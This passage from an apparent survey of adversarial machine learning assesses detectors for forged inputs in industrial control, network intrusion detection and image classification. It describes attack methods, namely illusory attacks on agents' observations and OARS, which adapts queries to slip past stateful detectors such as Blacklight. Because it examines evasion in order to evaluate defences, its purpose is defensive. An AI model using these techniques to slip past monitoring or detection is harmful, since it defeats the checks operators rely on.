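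The attacker had no model of the plant and used replayed recordings, constant values or signals with simulated noise as false readings. Three of the four detectors missed many of these attacks. In some tests, constant values reduced *recall*, the share of anomalous moments that a detector flags, to zero. Erba and Tippenhauer add that a person looking at the readings could have spotted the attacks.

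Genuine readings have three properties: different sensors agree, each reading follows plausibly from the previous one, and each signal keeps its usual average and spread. An attacker can exploit any of these that a detector doesn't check. PASAD, for example, is a published design that learns each sensor separately. It cuts the signal into short overlapping windows and raises an alarm when a new window lies too far from the average of the normal ones. For a steadily fluctuating signal, that average window is nearly a flat line, so a reading frozen at its usual average should score as more normal than most genuine readings.

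A frozen level also conflicts with a running pump, but a detector that examines one sensor at a time cannot detect that conflict. The fourth detector resisted the attacks, and Erba and Tippenhauer attribute this to the properties it checked. They also cite earlier work in which attackers hid anomalies from deep-learning detectors, the family that includes autoencoders, without access to the detectors' inner workings. Good results on recorded attacks are therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned physics, since it may only have learned what those attacks looked like.

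### Network traffic in 2026

Two recent studies of intrusion detection seem to conflict. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) reports a large success for the defender. The study used 6.3 million traffic records from NF-UQ-NIDS, which combines several earlier datasets and covers twenty kinds of attack. Eight standard programs altered malicious records until they fooled a neural network, and fifteen detection models then classified the results. These models detected an average of 87% of malicious records in the clean data and 67% when the test included the altered ones.

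The defence is a second classifier that labels each record as normal, attack or adversarial. It combines many decision trees and learns from both clean and altered records. Only 3% of the altered records passed as normal. For undefended models, the paper gives this figure as 41% in one place and 56% in another. Seven of the eight programs never succeeded against the defence, and the eighth succeeded 27% of the time.

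However, the attacker did not know about the defence, and the defender had trained on the same eight programs used in the test. Another classifier could identify with 97% accuracy which program had altered a record, so the programs leave recognisable marks, which the defence may be detecting. Carlini and Wagner's built-in second classifier caught 98.5% of adversarial digits under similar conditions in 2017, but failed every time once the attacker took it into account. Alatawi limits the claim to the attacks tested, and notes that the programs altered the numbers in each record without checking that real packets could produce them.

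The paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate, but the defence's average scores of 0.98 and the make-up of the test data are consistent with a rate of up to about 2%. At 2%, a network with a million ordinary connections a day would have 20,000 false alarms daily.

In *NetDiffuser*, Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who tries to make malicious traffic look natural. They use a *diffusion model*, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data in many small steps. The attack adds noise to a real record and then removes it step by step. At each step it slightly changes 16 to 30 selected fields to help fool the intrusion detector, and the next step pulls the record back towards realistic traffic. The attacker has full access to the intrusion detector's main model, but the method does not use the separate detectors that look for adversarial records.

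Kumar and colleagues tested the diffusion attack against two of these detectors. Artifact combines Feinman and colleagues' density and dropout scores. MANDA looks for records that lie close to the model's decision boundary, or whose position among known traffic conflicts with the model's answer. The table compares an ordinary PGD attack with the diffusion version. The detector columns show *AUC*, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial record as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

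| Dataset | Artifact's AUC, PGD → NetDiffuser | MANDA's AUC, PGD → NetDiffuser | Main model's accuracy: no attack, PGD, NetDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 → 0.48 | 0.92 → 0.76 | 89%, 16%, 67% |
| CICIDS2017 | 0.99 → 0.54 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 95%, 6%, 72% |
| CICDDoS2019 | 0.92 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.93 | 100%, 1%, 71% |

Artifact became almost useless on two of the three datasets, even though the attacker had not targeted it. MANDA did better. But NetDiffuser was less effective than PGD against the main model, as the last column shows. PGD fooled the model on most records, while NetDiffuser fooled it on between a quarter and a third of the records the model had previously classified correctly.

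Kumar and colleagues calculate attack success from the accuracy that remains after MANDA has removed the records it flags as adversarial. By that measure, NetDiffuser succeeded on 46% of the UNSW-NB15 data and PGD on 28%. But MANDA itself seems to have caused part of the drop in accuracy. The main model was 67% accurate on the NetDiffuser records before MANDA removed any, and 48% accurate on those that remained. MANDA must have discarded many records that the model had classified correctly, so the operator would have been better off without it.

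These results don't include the share of adversarial records either detector would catch at a tolerable false-alarm rate. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner asked researchers to report detection at 1% false alarms, and AUC, which averages over all thresholds, cannot replace that figure. MANDA also took 50 minutes to process 2,000 records, or 1.5 seconds each, which on the hardware used would be far too slow for a busy network. The attack may also be hard to carry out, because the diffusion model learned from half of each dataset and an outsider may not be able to record that much of the target's traffic. The method also chooses fields that are only weakly correlated with the rest instead of enforcing relational constraints, so a check of those constraints might reject some of its records.

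### A ceiling on detection

NetDiffuser succeeds by making attacked records statistically similar to genuine ones, and a simple inequality shows how far that can take an attacker. Any detector flags some set of inputs A. Let P(A) be the share of genuine inputs in that set, which is the false-alarm rate, and Q(A) the share of attacked inputs in it, which is the detection rate. The *total variation distance* d is the largest possible difference between Q(A) and P(A) over all sets A. It follows that

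detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + d

If the distance is 0.1 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, no detector can catch more than 11% of attacks. More data, a larger network or a better scoring method would not raise this limit.

A detector can reach this ceiling only in favourable cases, such as when some value makes up 1% of genuine inputs and 11% of attacked ones. Suppose instead that 50% of genuine readings are low, 40% medium and 10% high, and that an attack changes these shares to 40%, 40% and 20%. The distance is again 0.1. The best detector looks for high readings, but to keep false alarms at 1% it can flag only one in ten of them, so it catches just 2% of attacked inputs.

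The distance depends on what the detector examines. If ten independent readings each have a distance of 0.1, the distance between sequences of ten can be as large as 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. This is why the CUSUM could catch errors that the one-step test missed. A watermark also increases the distance between genuine and replayed readings.

### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues studied attackers who try to keep the distance small over a whole sequence. These attackers target agents, which are programs that repeatedly observe their surroundings and act. In an *illusory attack*, the attacker falsifies the observations so that the agent chooses badly, while keeping the agent's full history of observations and actions statistically close to a normal one. In a perfect illusory attack, attacked and normal histories have the same distribution, so the distance is zero and any detector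 limited to that history flags attacked sequences as often as genuine ones.

For example, a display might show a warehouse robot each morning whether to fetch a parcel from the left or the right shelf, with each side equally likely. If an attacker swaps the two, the robot goes to the wrong shelf every time. It still goes left on about half of the days, so nothing in its own records is unusual, assuming it never finds out whether it fetched the correct parcel.

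Perfect attacks need this kind of symmetry. If the display normally showed "left" on 70% of days, the swap would reduce that to 30%, and a few weeks of records would probably reveal it. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore also consider imperfect attacks, for which they limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of difference. A divergence of at most 0.02 over the whole sequence guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.1. A detector with 1% false alarms could then catch at most 11% of the attacks, however long it watched.

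The inequality applies only to the evidence that the detector uses, so the best defense against an illusory attack is usually another source of evidence. For example, a customer who receives the wrong parcel would expose the robot's attacker on the first day.

### From detecting attacks to classifying them correctly

The distance between genuine and attacked inputs is hard to measure for images or traffic records, so researchers can rarely calculate the ceiling. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) provides a limit that they can compare with published results.

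A model with a detector is robust at distance ε for a genuine input if it accepts and correctly classifies that input, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. An ordinary classifier cannot reject inputs, so it must classify every altered version correctly. Tramèr proves that anyone with a robust detector at distance ε could build an ordinary classifier that is equally robust at distance ε/2, even though the option to reject seems to make the task easier.

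Suppose that ε is 4 and a genuine input has the value 40. An attacker changes it to 42, which is within ε/2. The new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on 42. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier returns the detector's answer.
2. If the detector rejects 42, the classifier searches everything within 2 of it, from 40 to 44, for an input that the detector accepts.
3. It returns the detector's answer for that input.

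The search must find something, because the detector accepts 40. Whatever it finds is at most 4 away from 40, and the detector gives no wrong answers within that distance, so the classifier's answer is right. The proof works for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it also applies beyond images. Tramèr compares it to the result that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

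The search in step 2 is easy when the input is a single number, but no known method can do it reliably in a reasonable time for a neural network with thousands of inputs. The result therefore doesn't provide a practical classifier. It also doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible, since a good detector might exist even if the matching classifier is too slow to use.

Tramèr uses it to test whether claims about detectors are plausible. If a detector is robust for 90% of CIFAR-10 photographs when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, then a slow classifier exists that is robust for 90% of them at up to 4 steps. The best known classifier reached about 79% at 4 steps. The slow classifier would need no more training data than the detector, and research suggests that robust classifiers are limited by a shortage of data rather than computing power. A claim of such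 a detector should therefore meet the same scepticism as a claim of a sudden breakthrough in classification.

Twelve of the fourteen published detectors that Tramèr examined implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. None of the papers had mentioned this, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors completely. The best results for detectors with a mathematical guarantee closely matched the theorem's prediction, so the test does not reject every detector.

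### What a detector can still achieve

Detectors can still be useful despite both limits. Tramèr's theorem concerns the worst altered input within a given distance, and an attacker who doesn't know about the detector has no reason to choose that one. Most of the high detection rates above were measured against such attackers, and they may be a fair guide to how well a detector would work against someone using a standard attack program without adapting it. The rates are unreliable once the attacker learns how the defence works, or can guess well enough to train a copy.

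A detector can also make an attack harder. To evade dropout, Carlini and Wagner had to change photographs about five times as much. Those changes were still invisible, but the changes to the digits were becoming large enough for people to notice. The same increase could stop an attacker with little freedom, such as an applicant who can exaggerate an income only slightly before a payslip contradicts it.

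NetDiffuser's results show another drawback of evading detection. On CICDDoS2019, PGD fooled the main model on nearly every record but was easy to detect with MANDA, while the more natural-looking version left the model 71% accurate. An attacker who needs only one malicious connection to get through would accept the lower success rate, but one who needs thousands might not. Neither study tested an attacker who optimised against both the detector and the model, so the difficulty of evading both remains unknown.

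## Checks on the sender and on the sequence of queries

The detectors described so far examine an input's values. A defender can also check where an input came from and which inputs came before it. Either check can expose a forged input whose values look ordinary.

### A tag on every message

A *message authentication code*, or MAC, is a short tag that a sender calculates from a message and a secret key. The receiver has the same key, repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. The gauge at the tank could calculate

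tag = MAC(key, gauge name, level, time, counter)

where the counter rises by one with every report. Suppose the gauge reports 9 metres at 14:05, as report 1,041. An attacker on the link who changes the 9 to a 5 also needs a new tag, and without the key can only guess it. If the tag has 128 bits, a guess has about 1 chance in 10^38 of being right.

A recorded message already carries a valid tag, so the counter is needed to stop replays. A controller that has accepted report 1,041 will reject a recording of report 812. An attacker could instead hold back report 1,042 and deliver it twenty minutes later, when its number is still new. The time in the message exposes this delay, as long as the two clocks agree and the attacker cannot change them. An attacker can still block the reports, so the controller also needs a rule for what to do when none arrive.

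Unlike a watermark, a MAC does not disturb the pump, but it protects a reading only after the gauge has calculated the tag. An attacker who controls the gauge's software can make it tag a false reading of 5. The attacker can also replay old levels, each with a current time, a new counter and a valid tag, though a watermark could still catch that replay.

A tag does not help against the loan applicant, who is the legitimate sender. The lender would do better with a payslip that the employer has authenticated. A MAC would be a poor choice because the lender would need the employer's key to check it and could then forge payslips. A digital signature avoids this problem because the employer signs with a private key and the lender checks the signature with a public one.

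OWASP describes a similar scheme for AI system logs. Each entry has a signature covering the input, the output and details such as the model version, and a timestamp from an independent service. Someone who steals the signing key can still sign false entries, but the timestamp prevents them from backdating those entries.

### Proving that a detection test was run

An attacker inside a plant may suppress the alarm instead of evading the detector. A regulator who is told there were no alarms would normally have to inspect the plant's confidential data to confirm it. *zkSTAR* (Ramanan, Yamana and colleagues, 2025) instead uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let one party show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data.

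The utility first commits to a model of its plant and a chi-squared test. Each proof covers a short run of readings and includes hashes of the plant's estimated state at the start and end of the run. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and finding other data with the same code is practically impossible. The closing hash of one run must equal the opening hash of the next, so if the utility substitutes an old state, the hashes won't match. A final proof covers the test.

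In trials on two sets of industrial data, a proof took roughly 50 to 80 seconds to produce and usually under 1.5 seconds to check. At one reading a second and 16 readings per proof, ten minutes of data would take about 48 minutes to prove on one machine. That speed is acceptable for audits, where the regulator asks for particular periods, but too slow for continuous use.

Ramanan and colleagues prove that

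P(hidden attack, given a valid proof) ≤ ε + α + a negligible term

Here α is the test's significance level, and ε is the chance that the reported readings pass the test when the true ones would have failed. The zkSTAR paper assumes that ε is small and leaves bounding it to future work. But an attacker who forges readings to match the model's predictions makes ε large, and zkSTAR would then supply a valid proof that the test found nothing. The paper also assumes that the attacker has no lasting control of the sensors and alters data at only one point, that the initial setup of the proof system was honest, and that messages arrive unaltered, which a MAC can ensure.

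### Learning from the model's answers

The second kind of evidence is the history of queries. Suppose a lender's website shows applicants their chance of approval. An attacker enters an income of 46,000 and sees 48%, then enters 46,500 and sees 49%. By repeating this for each field, the attacker learns which changes help most, without access to the model itself.

Some attacks on image classifiers use thousands of queries to find an adversarial input. NES, a common method, adds slight random noise to an image many times and uses the classifier's outputs to estimate how to change the image. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the classifier already labels as the attacker wants, then moves it towards the original in small steps while keeping that label. Each query is a valid image, but most are nearly identical to earlier ones.

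*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that looks for this repetition. A neural network, trained to give similar numbers to an image and a rotated or brightened copy, turns each image into 256 numbers. The detector stores these numbers for each account. If a new query is too close, on average, to its 50 nearest neighbours in the account's history, the operator bans the account. The threshold would flag 0.1% of the training images if they arrived in random order.

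On small photographs, NES needed an average of 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 detections, while the Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and set off 288. Both were detected once every 51 queries, which is about the fastest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries. Both attacks eventually succeeded every time, but an attacker would have to open hundreds or thousands of accounts to carry them out.

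Chen and colleagues then tried to evade their own detector with *query blinding*, which alters each query enough to hide the repetition but not enough to change the model's answer. The best version, which used a neural network to make the alterations, succeeded 76% of the time but still caused 97 detections per attack. An attacker with one account could avoid each detection by first filling the query history with unrelated images. With a history of 10,000 queries and a price of $1.50 per thousand, this would raise the cost of one adversarial image from about $20 to about $1,500.

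### Fingerprints shared across accounts

Banning accounts achieves little if attackers can easily replace them. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each query with earlier queries from all accounts and rejects close repeats instead of banning the sender. It rounds the pixel values, cuts the image into overlapping segments, hashes each segment and keeps 50 of the hashes as a fingerprint. Rounding removes most small changes, so nearly identical images share many hashes. In its usual configuration, Blacklight rejects a query that shares more than about half of its hashes with an earlier one.

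Looking up hashes is fast even with millions of stored queries. Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries, and none succeeded even when the attacker continued after the first rejection. Li and colleagues argued that attackers who knew the method could not tune their changes to avoid a match, because hashes cannot be reversed.

### Attacks that adjust to the detector

Attackers learn from each rejection that two queries were too similar, so they do not need to work backwards. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) uses this information in a method called OARS. The attacker first searches for the smallest spacing between queries that the detector accepts, then runs an ordinary attack with that spacing and redraws any query that the detector rejects.

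Suppose a lender's detector rejects any application whose income is within 1,000 of an earlier one. The attacker finds that a gap of 500 fails and a gap of 2,000 works, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest gap that failed and the smallest that worked. A gap of 1,250 works, 875 fails, and about 1,060 works. Comparing incomes 1,060 apart gives a rougher idea of the model's behaviour than comparing incomes 500 apart, but it is often good enough.

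Feng and colleagues added OARS to six existing attacks. The table gives the range of success rates across the six and the average number of queries for the most successful one. In the last row, for IIoT-SDA, a detector for malware on industrial devices, three attacks tied at 100%, so the query count is for the fastest of them.

| Detector and data | Standard attacks | With OARS | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
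| Blacklight, small photographs | 0% | 81–99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight, large photographs | 0% | 38–100% | 10,551 |
| Blacklight, faces | 0% | 73–100% | 7,719 |
| IIoT-SDA, malware | 0–91% | 30–100% | 615 |

Blacklight slowed the attacks only slightly. On small photographs, NES needed about 900 queries without a defence and 1,540 when it used OARS against Blacklight. The extra queries cost less than a dollar at typical prices. The largest added cost for any attack was about $18.

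Hiding the model's probabilities may help more. On large photographs, the NES attack, which uses these probabilities, always made the model give the chosen wrong answer. Two attacks that used only the model's final answer succeeded half the time, and needed about 28,000 and 38,000 queries. The comparison is rough because these two attacks measure the size of a change differently from NES.

Feng and colleagues also tried to repair Blacklight. When they replaced its fingerprint with either of two standard image-matching codes, NES still succeeded at least 96% of the time. When they combined Blacklight with PIHA, a detector that uses another kind of fingerprint, the six attacks still succeeded between 63% and 95% of the time. The attacker treats a rejection from either detector the same way. They also considered answering suspicious queries at random instead of rejecting them, but a random answer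 may be wrong for an unaltered image, which gives the attacker an error without any change to the image.

The method also works on text, though less well. Blacklight reduced the success rate of an attack that swaps words for synonyms from 100% to 0%, and an early version of OARS raised it back to 78%. That version changed a fifth of the words on average, which a reader might notice.

### Honest users who repeat themselves

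A defender can loosen the matching rule to reject queries that resemble each other less, but this also rejects more legitimate queries. When Feng and colleagues did this with Blacklight, its false-alarm rate on about a million images rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. For a service with a million queries a day, those false-alarm rates would mean an increase from 2,000 to 9,000 false alarms a day. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of fingerprints, so tuning the threshold would not fully remove this trade-off.

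The false-alarm rates above may also be lower than those in real use, because they come from collections of separate images. A real customer might upload ten photographs of the same dented car, and thousands of people might upload the same popular picture. Loan records would probably cause even more false alarms, because two teachers on the same pay scale who each want 10,000 over three years could send almost identical applications, and an honest borrower might try several amounts before choosing one.

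Later detectors keep the same basic design. *AdvQDet* (2024), for example, uses a newly tuned neural network to compare each query with the most similar one in its history. An attacker can still search for how far apart queries must be to avoid detection, so *AdvQDet*'s results against standard attacks matter less than its results against an attack like OARS.

### Adding noise when behaviour changes

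An intrusion detector often cannot reject traffic for being repetitive, because ordinary traffic is repetitive too. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini try to mislead the attacker instead in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (December 2025). Their defence watches for sudden changes in signals such as response time and processor use, which may mean someone is probing the system. Then, before the detector classifies the traffic, the defence adds random noise to the measurements that have shifted most, so the attacker should learn less from each answer.

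They report higher accuracy under all three attacks they tested, but the detector found fewer of the malicious records.

| Attack | Accuracy, without → with the defence | Malicious records found, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Slow probing | 85% → 89% | 18% → 3% |
| Attack prepared on another model | 25% → 62% | 95% → 42% |
| Search along the decision boundary | 17% → 90% | 10% → 1% |

Accuracy can rise in this way because about 89% of the traffic was harmless. A program that never raised an alarm would be 89.06% accurate on this data, the same accuracy the defended detector had under slow probing. For the attack prepared on another model, the text gives an accuracy of 89.1%, but the results table gives 61.5%. The boundary test covered only 100 records.

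Ennaji and colleagues also report 99.3% accuracy when the defence runs only after a suspicious change. But in that case the defence altered only 100 of 1.3 million records, and the detector was just as accurate before any attack. They suggest that misled attackers will become careless and expose themselves, but they did not measure this. Until someone does, these results are a reason not to use the defence.

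### Rate limits and many accounts

A rate limit restricts how many queries a system accepts in a given time. OWASP recommends one limit for each user and another for all users combined, and says that these slow attacks rather than prevent them. In its example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week at one query a minute. The NES attack that beat Blacklight on small photographs would take about 26 hours at that rate, or under three hours with ten accounts. A limit on total use would slow the ten accounts, but an attacker could use it up and lock out everyone else. Some systems, such as an emergency dispatch service or a network monitor that has to examine all traffic, cannot have rate limits.

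Detectors that keep a separate history for each account have become much weaker as attacks have come to need fewer queries. Feng and colleagues ran newer attacks, without OARS's spacing, against the 2019 detector. Two of these, for which any wrong answer counted as success, needed only two or three accounts and succeeded at least 98% of the time. Attacks that had to produce a particular wrong answer needed 18 to 21 accounts.

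A shared history like Blacklight's makes extra accounts less useful, but the operator has to clear it periodically to save space. An attacker could wait for each clearing before sending another query. With daily clearing, the Blacklight paper estimates that even the fastest attack would take about three years this way. An attack that needed fewer queries would take less time but would still be impractical for most purposes.

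### Attacks without close repeats

Some attackers don't need to send similar queries. Chen and colleagues note that their image classifier was 92% accurate, so an attacker who wanted any error at all would expect to find one after sending about 13 ordinary photographs.

An attacker can also train a substitute model, use it to develop the adversarial input, and send only the finished input to the real system. The defender never sees this preparation, so cannot detect it from the query history. Li and colleagues considered such attacks less successful than query-based ones, and Feng and colleagues left them out of their tests. These attacks may be a greater threat in lending, because Lending Club's records are public and the records crafted against neural networks also fooled tree models.

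Chen and colleagues propose combining their detector with *ensemble adversarial training*, in which the defender trains the model on attacks developed against several other models. In their test, when the attacker would accept any wrong answer, inputs developed on a substitute model caused errors 59% to 74% of the time before the training and 14% to 16% after it. The error rate on unaltered photographs, however, rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

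## Whether several layers do better than one

Chen and colleagues proposed combining a query detector with ensemble adversarial training because each covers attacks that the other misses. The general argument for layered detection has five premises:

1. The legal set contains inputs that cause wrong decisions.
2. Attackers can find these inputs and submit them.
3. Stricter validity rules cannot exclude them all without also rejecting genuine inputs.
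4. Another layer has evidence that the validity checks lack.
5. The harm that the extra layers prevent is greater than their cost.

Most of the dispute is about how real attackers behave and whether extra layers really add new evidence.

### Harmful inputs that pass the rules

The forged level of 5 metres and the exaggerated income both pass the rules and cause wrong decisions. But many of the successful attacks in research papers may not be genuine adversarial examples. According to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, 44 of its 53 studies dealt with feasibility in some way, but only 28 enforced rules that link fields, and only six considered whether the altered record still deserved its original answer. In the review's example, a loan applicant's status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one field changes, but a model that now rejects the application is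 right to do so.

This is a good reason to distrust published success rates, but the premise requires only that some harmful inputs exist. The review also cites Kireev and colleagues, who argue that a threat is real whenever the attacker reaches their goal with a feasible record, even if the right answer for that record has changed.

### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 on which a security company's detector was uncertain. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

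Gradient attacks may be especially hard for outsiders to use against intrusion detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that a real attacker has no access to the detector's gradients and that detectors are not built to answer outsiders' queries. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that attacks are even harder when the operator keeps retraining the model.

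These are strong objections to the methods in much of the research, but the premise does not require gradients. The old tricks still worked against a modern detector. Apruzzese and colleagues also describe a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, in as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could make random changes and keep the best ones.

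The evidence doesn't rule out gradient attacks either. A database of reported incidents leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. The 9,000 pages were ones the detector classified with low confidence, so they would not include a page that it confidently classified as harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

Real attackers do get past several layers. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months. Every message had passed all the security layers in place before a recipient caught it. The sample includes only messages that got through, so it doesn't show how many the layers stopped.

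If most attackers use simple methods, a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge is still useful, as Apruzzese and colleagues argue.

### Where tighter rules stop working

A lender could respond to false incomes by restricting the figures its form accepts. Suppose 2,000 applicants state an income of 48,000 and 40 of them are lying. A rule that rejects 48,000 would turn away the 1,960 honest applicants, and it would stop the other 40 only until they entered a different figure, such as 47,900. No rule based only on the stated income can separate the two groups, because their entries are identical.

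Tighter rules can work when the designer chooses which values an input can take. If a machine has three settings and each is safe at any time, the control panel can accept only those three. Engineers should do this where they can. But a tank gauge must be able to report any level the tank may reach, so the operator needs a second source to detect a false reading, and comparing the two sources adds another layer.

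### Misses that overlap

If three layers each miss 20% of attacks and their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8%. If they all miss the same attacks, it is still 20%, and the second and third layers have achieved nothing.

Even a partial overlap in what the layers miss removes most of the benefit. Suppose that one attack in ten evades every layer, and that the layers' errors on the other attacks are independent. If each layer misses 20% of all attacks, it misses about 11% of those others. The three layers together then miss 10.1% of all attacks, and adding more layers of the same kind would not bring this below 10%.

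*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether combining weak detectors makes a strong one. The combined system used three detectors for small photographs and raised an alarm if any of them did. Two were additional classifiers, one examining the image and the other examining the model's inner features, and the third was a density detector. The attacker knew all three. At each step, the attack tried to lower the highest of the three suspicion scores while pushing the model towards a wrong answer.

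The attack needed an average change of 0.11 without any detector and 0.18 with all three, and people still could not see the larger change. These figures are the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1.

He and colleagues also made images that fooled one detector and tried them on the other two. The table gives the share that passed.

| Images made to fool | Passed the image classifier | Passed the inner-feature classifier | Passed the density detector |
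|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-feature classifier | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

They attribute the combination's failure to this overlap. The 96% and 92% probably exaggerate the overlap, since Carlini and Wagner had already found the density detector ineffective on photographs, and a detector that misses nearly everything will miss these images too. In the bottom row, which is more favourable to layers, an attacker who had prepared only for the density detector would have failed about four times in five against either of the others. The combination therefore gave some protection against an attacker who knew about one detector, but very little against an attacker who knew about all three.

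Adding more detectors of the same kind may not help. He et al. also attacked a system for handwritten digits that combines one general classifier with 20 specialists, each trained on some of the digits. For every image they tried, they found an altered version that the general classifier and all the relevant specialists mislabelled in the same way. The alterations were on average 81% larger than those that fooled a single classifier, but still small. *ATHENA* (2020) argues that many diverse weak defences can complement each other where two or three cannot. Its defence combines the outputs of classifiers that are each trained on data transformed in a different way. But every classifier still receives a version of the same image, which the attacker fully controls.

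The result does not settle whether layers help in other systems, because the three detectors shared a single source of evidence. At the tank, an attacker who can forge the gauge but cannot reach the flow meter cannot lower both suspicion scores at once. The tabular review describes a similar design for network traffic, by Debicha and colleagues, with a separate model for each of three groups of fields: those the attacker can change directly, those that depend on other fields, and those the attacker cannot change. No alteration can affect the output of the third model, so its errors do not depend on the attacker's skill, though it may be weak if its fields reveal little.

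### False alarms and the rule for combining layers

Extra layers also add false alarms. If three layers each flag 1% of genuine inputs independently, the share that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%

Suppose a network carries a million connections a day, 100 of them attacks, and each layer catches 80% of attacks. The table shows how different rules for combining the layers would perform if all the layers' errors were independent.

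| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 80 | 9,999 | 1 in 126 |
| Any of three layers | 99 | 29,698 | 1 in 300 |
| At least two of three | 90 | 298 | about 1 in 4 |
| All three | 51 | 1 | nearly all |

The rule in the second row catches the most attacks, but its alarms are the least likely to be real. An analyst would check about 300 alarms for each real one, and might stop checking carefully long before that. The two-of-three rule seems much better, since it catches more attacks than one layer and has about 3% as many false alarms. However, a genuine input that triggers one layer often triggers the others too. A reading from the worst storm on record could set off both a rate limit and a learned detector, so an operator using the two-of-three rule would get more than 298 false alarms.

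An adaptive attacker needs only one harmful input that the combined system accepts. If any of the three layers can raise the alarm, that input has to pass all three. If two layers must agree to raise it, the input has to pass only two, and if all three must agree, it has to pass only one. Requiring layers to agree saves analysts' time but can make the attack easier.

The attacker may also be able to keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.8% chance of passing, an attacker who tries at random needs 125 attempts on average, compared with five against a single layer. This helps the defender if each attempt takes effort or risks exposure, but it helps little if attempts are easy and carry no risk, or if the attacker can calculate a passing input as He and colleagues did.

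Apruzzese and colleagues cite Facebook's spam filter as an example of layers that limit such attempts. Its first layers are meant to stop attacks that send large numbers of messages, and few messages reach the deep-learning model at the end. The final decision draws on several layers and is delayed. A spammer who sees only this delayed result would find it hard to tell which layer caught a message, or to run a search like OARS, which depends on seeing each rejection.

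### Whether the protection is worth its cost

*A No-Defense Defense* argues that most defences against gradient attacks on intrusion detectors are expensive and bring little return. Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2022) also want any added protection to be economically justified. They say no system is foolproof, so a defence should aim to raise the attacker's costs.

Under the any-of-three rule, adding the second and third layers catches 19 more attacks a day than using the first layer alone, but it also adds about 19,700 false alarms. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each false alarm, every extra attack caught takes roughly 85 hours of work. A power company might accept this to prevent a blackout, but a company that only wants less spam would not.

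Researchers rarely report the figures needed for such a calculation. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

Operators can reduce computation with a *cascade*, in which a layer that needs little computation examines every input and passes selected ones to a layer that needs more. The savings and the risks depend on which inputs the first layer passes on.

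### Two combinations for network traffic

*Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks traffic a second time if it seems harmless. In the first layer, seven models classify each record and an eighth combines their answers, a method called stacking. If the result is "malicious", the system raises an alarm at once. If it is "benign", an autoencoder trained on normal traffic checks the record again. The table shows the detection rate with and without each part.

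| Data | Stacking alone | With autoencoder | With adversarial training | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 72.4% | 77.8% | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 86.1% | 86.2% | 99.8% | 99.97% |

Adversarial training helped far more than the second layer. A second layer that can only add alarms cannot lower the detection rate, even if it flags records at random, so these gains mean little without a count of the false alarms it adds. Soltani and colleagues set the autoencoder's threshold at the 95th percentile of its errors on validation data. If those data were normal traffic, the autoencoder alone would flag about 5% of normal records.

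Their other results include F1 scores, which account for both misses and false alarms. On NSL-KDD, the layered system scored higher than each of seven ordinary classifiers. On UNSW-NB15, a nearest-neighbour classifier without adversarial training scored higher than the layered system on unaltered traffic (81.5 against 73.6) and under both attacks.

Neither set of adversarial records was designed to fool both layers together. One set came from a network trained to fool another network and three simple classifiers, and the other came from a one-step gradient attack on a separate neural network. An adaptive attacker would look for records that the stacking layer classifies as benign and the autoencoder reconstructs well.

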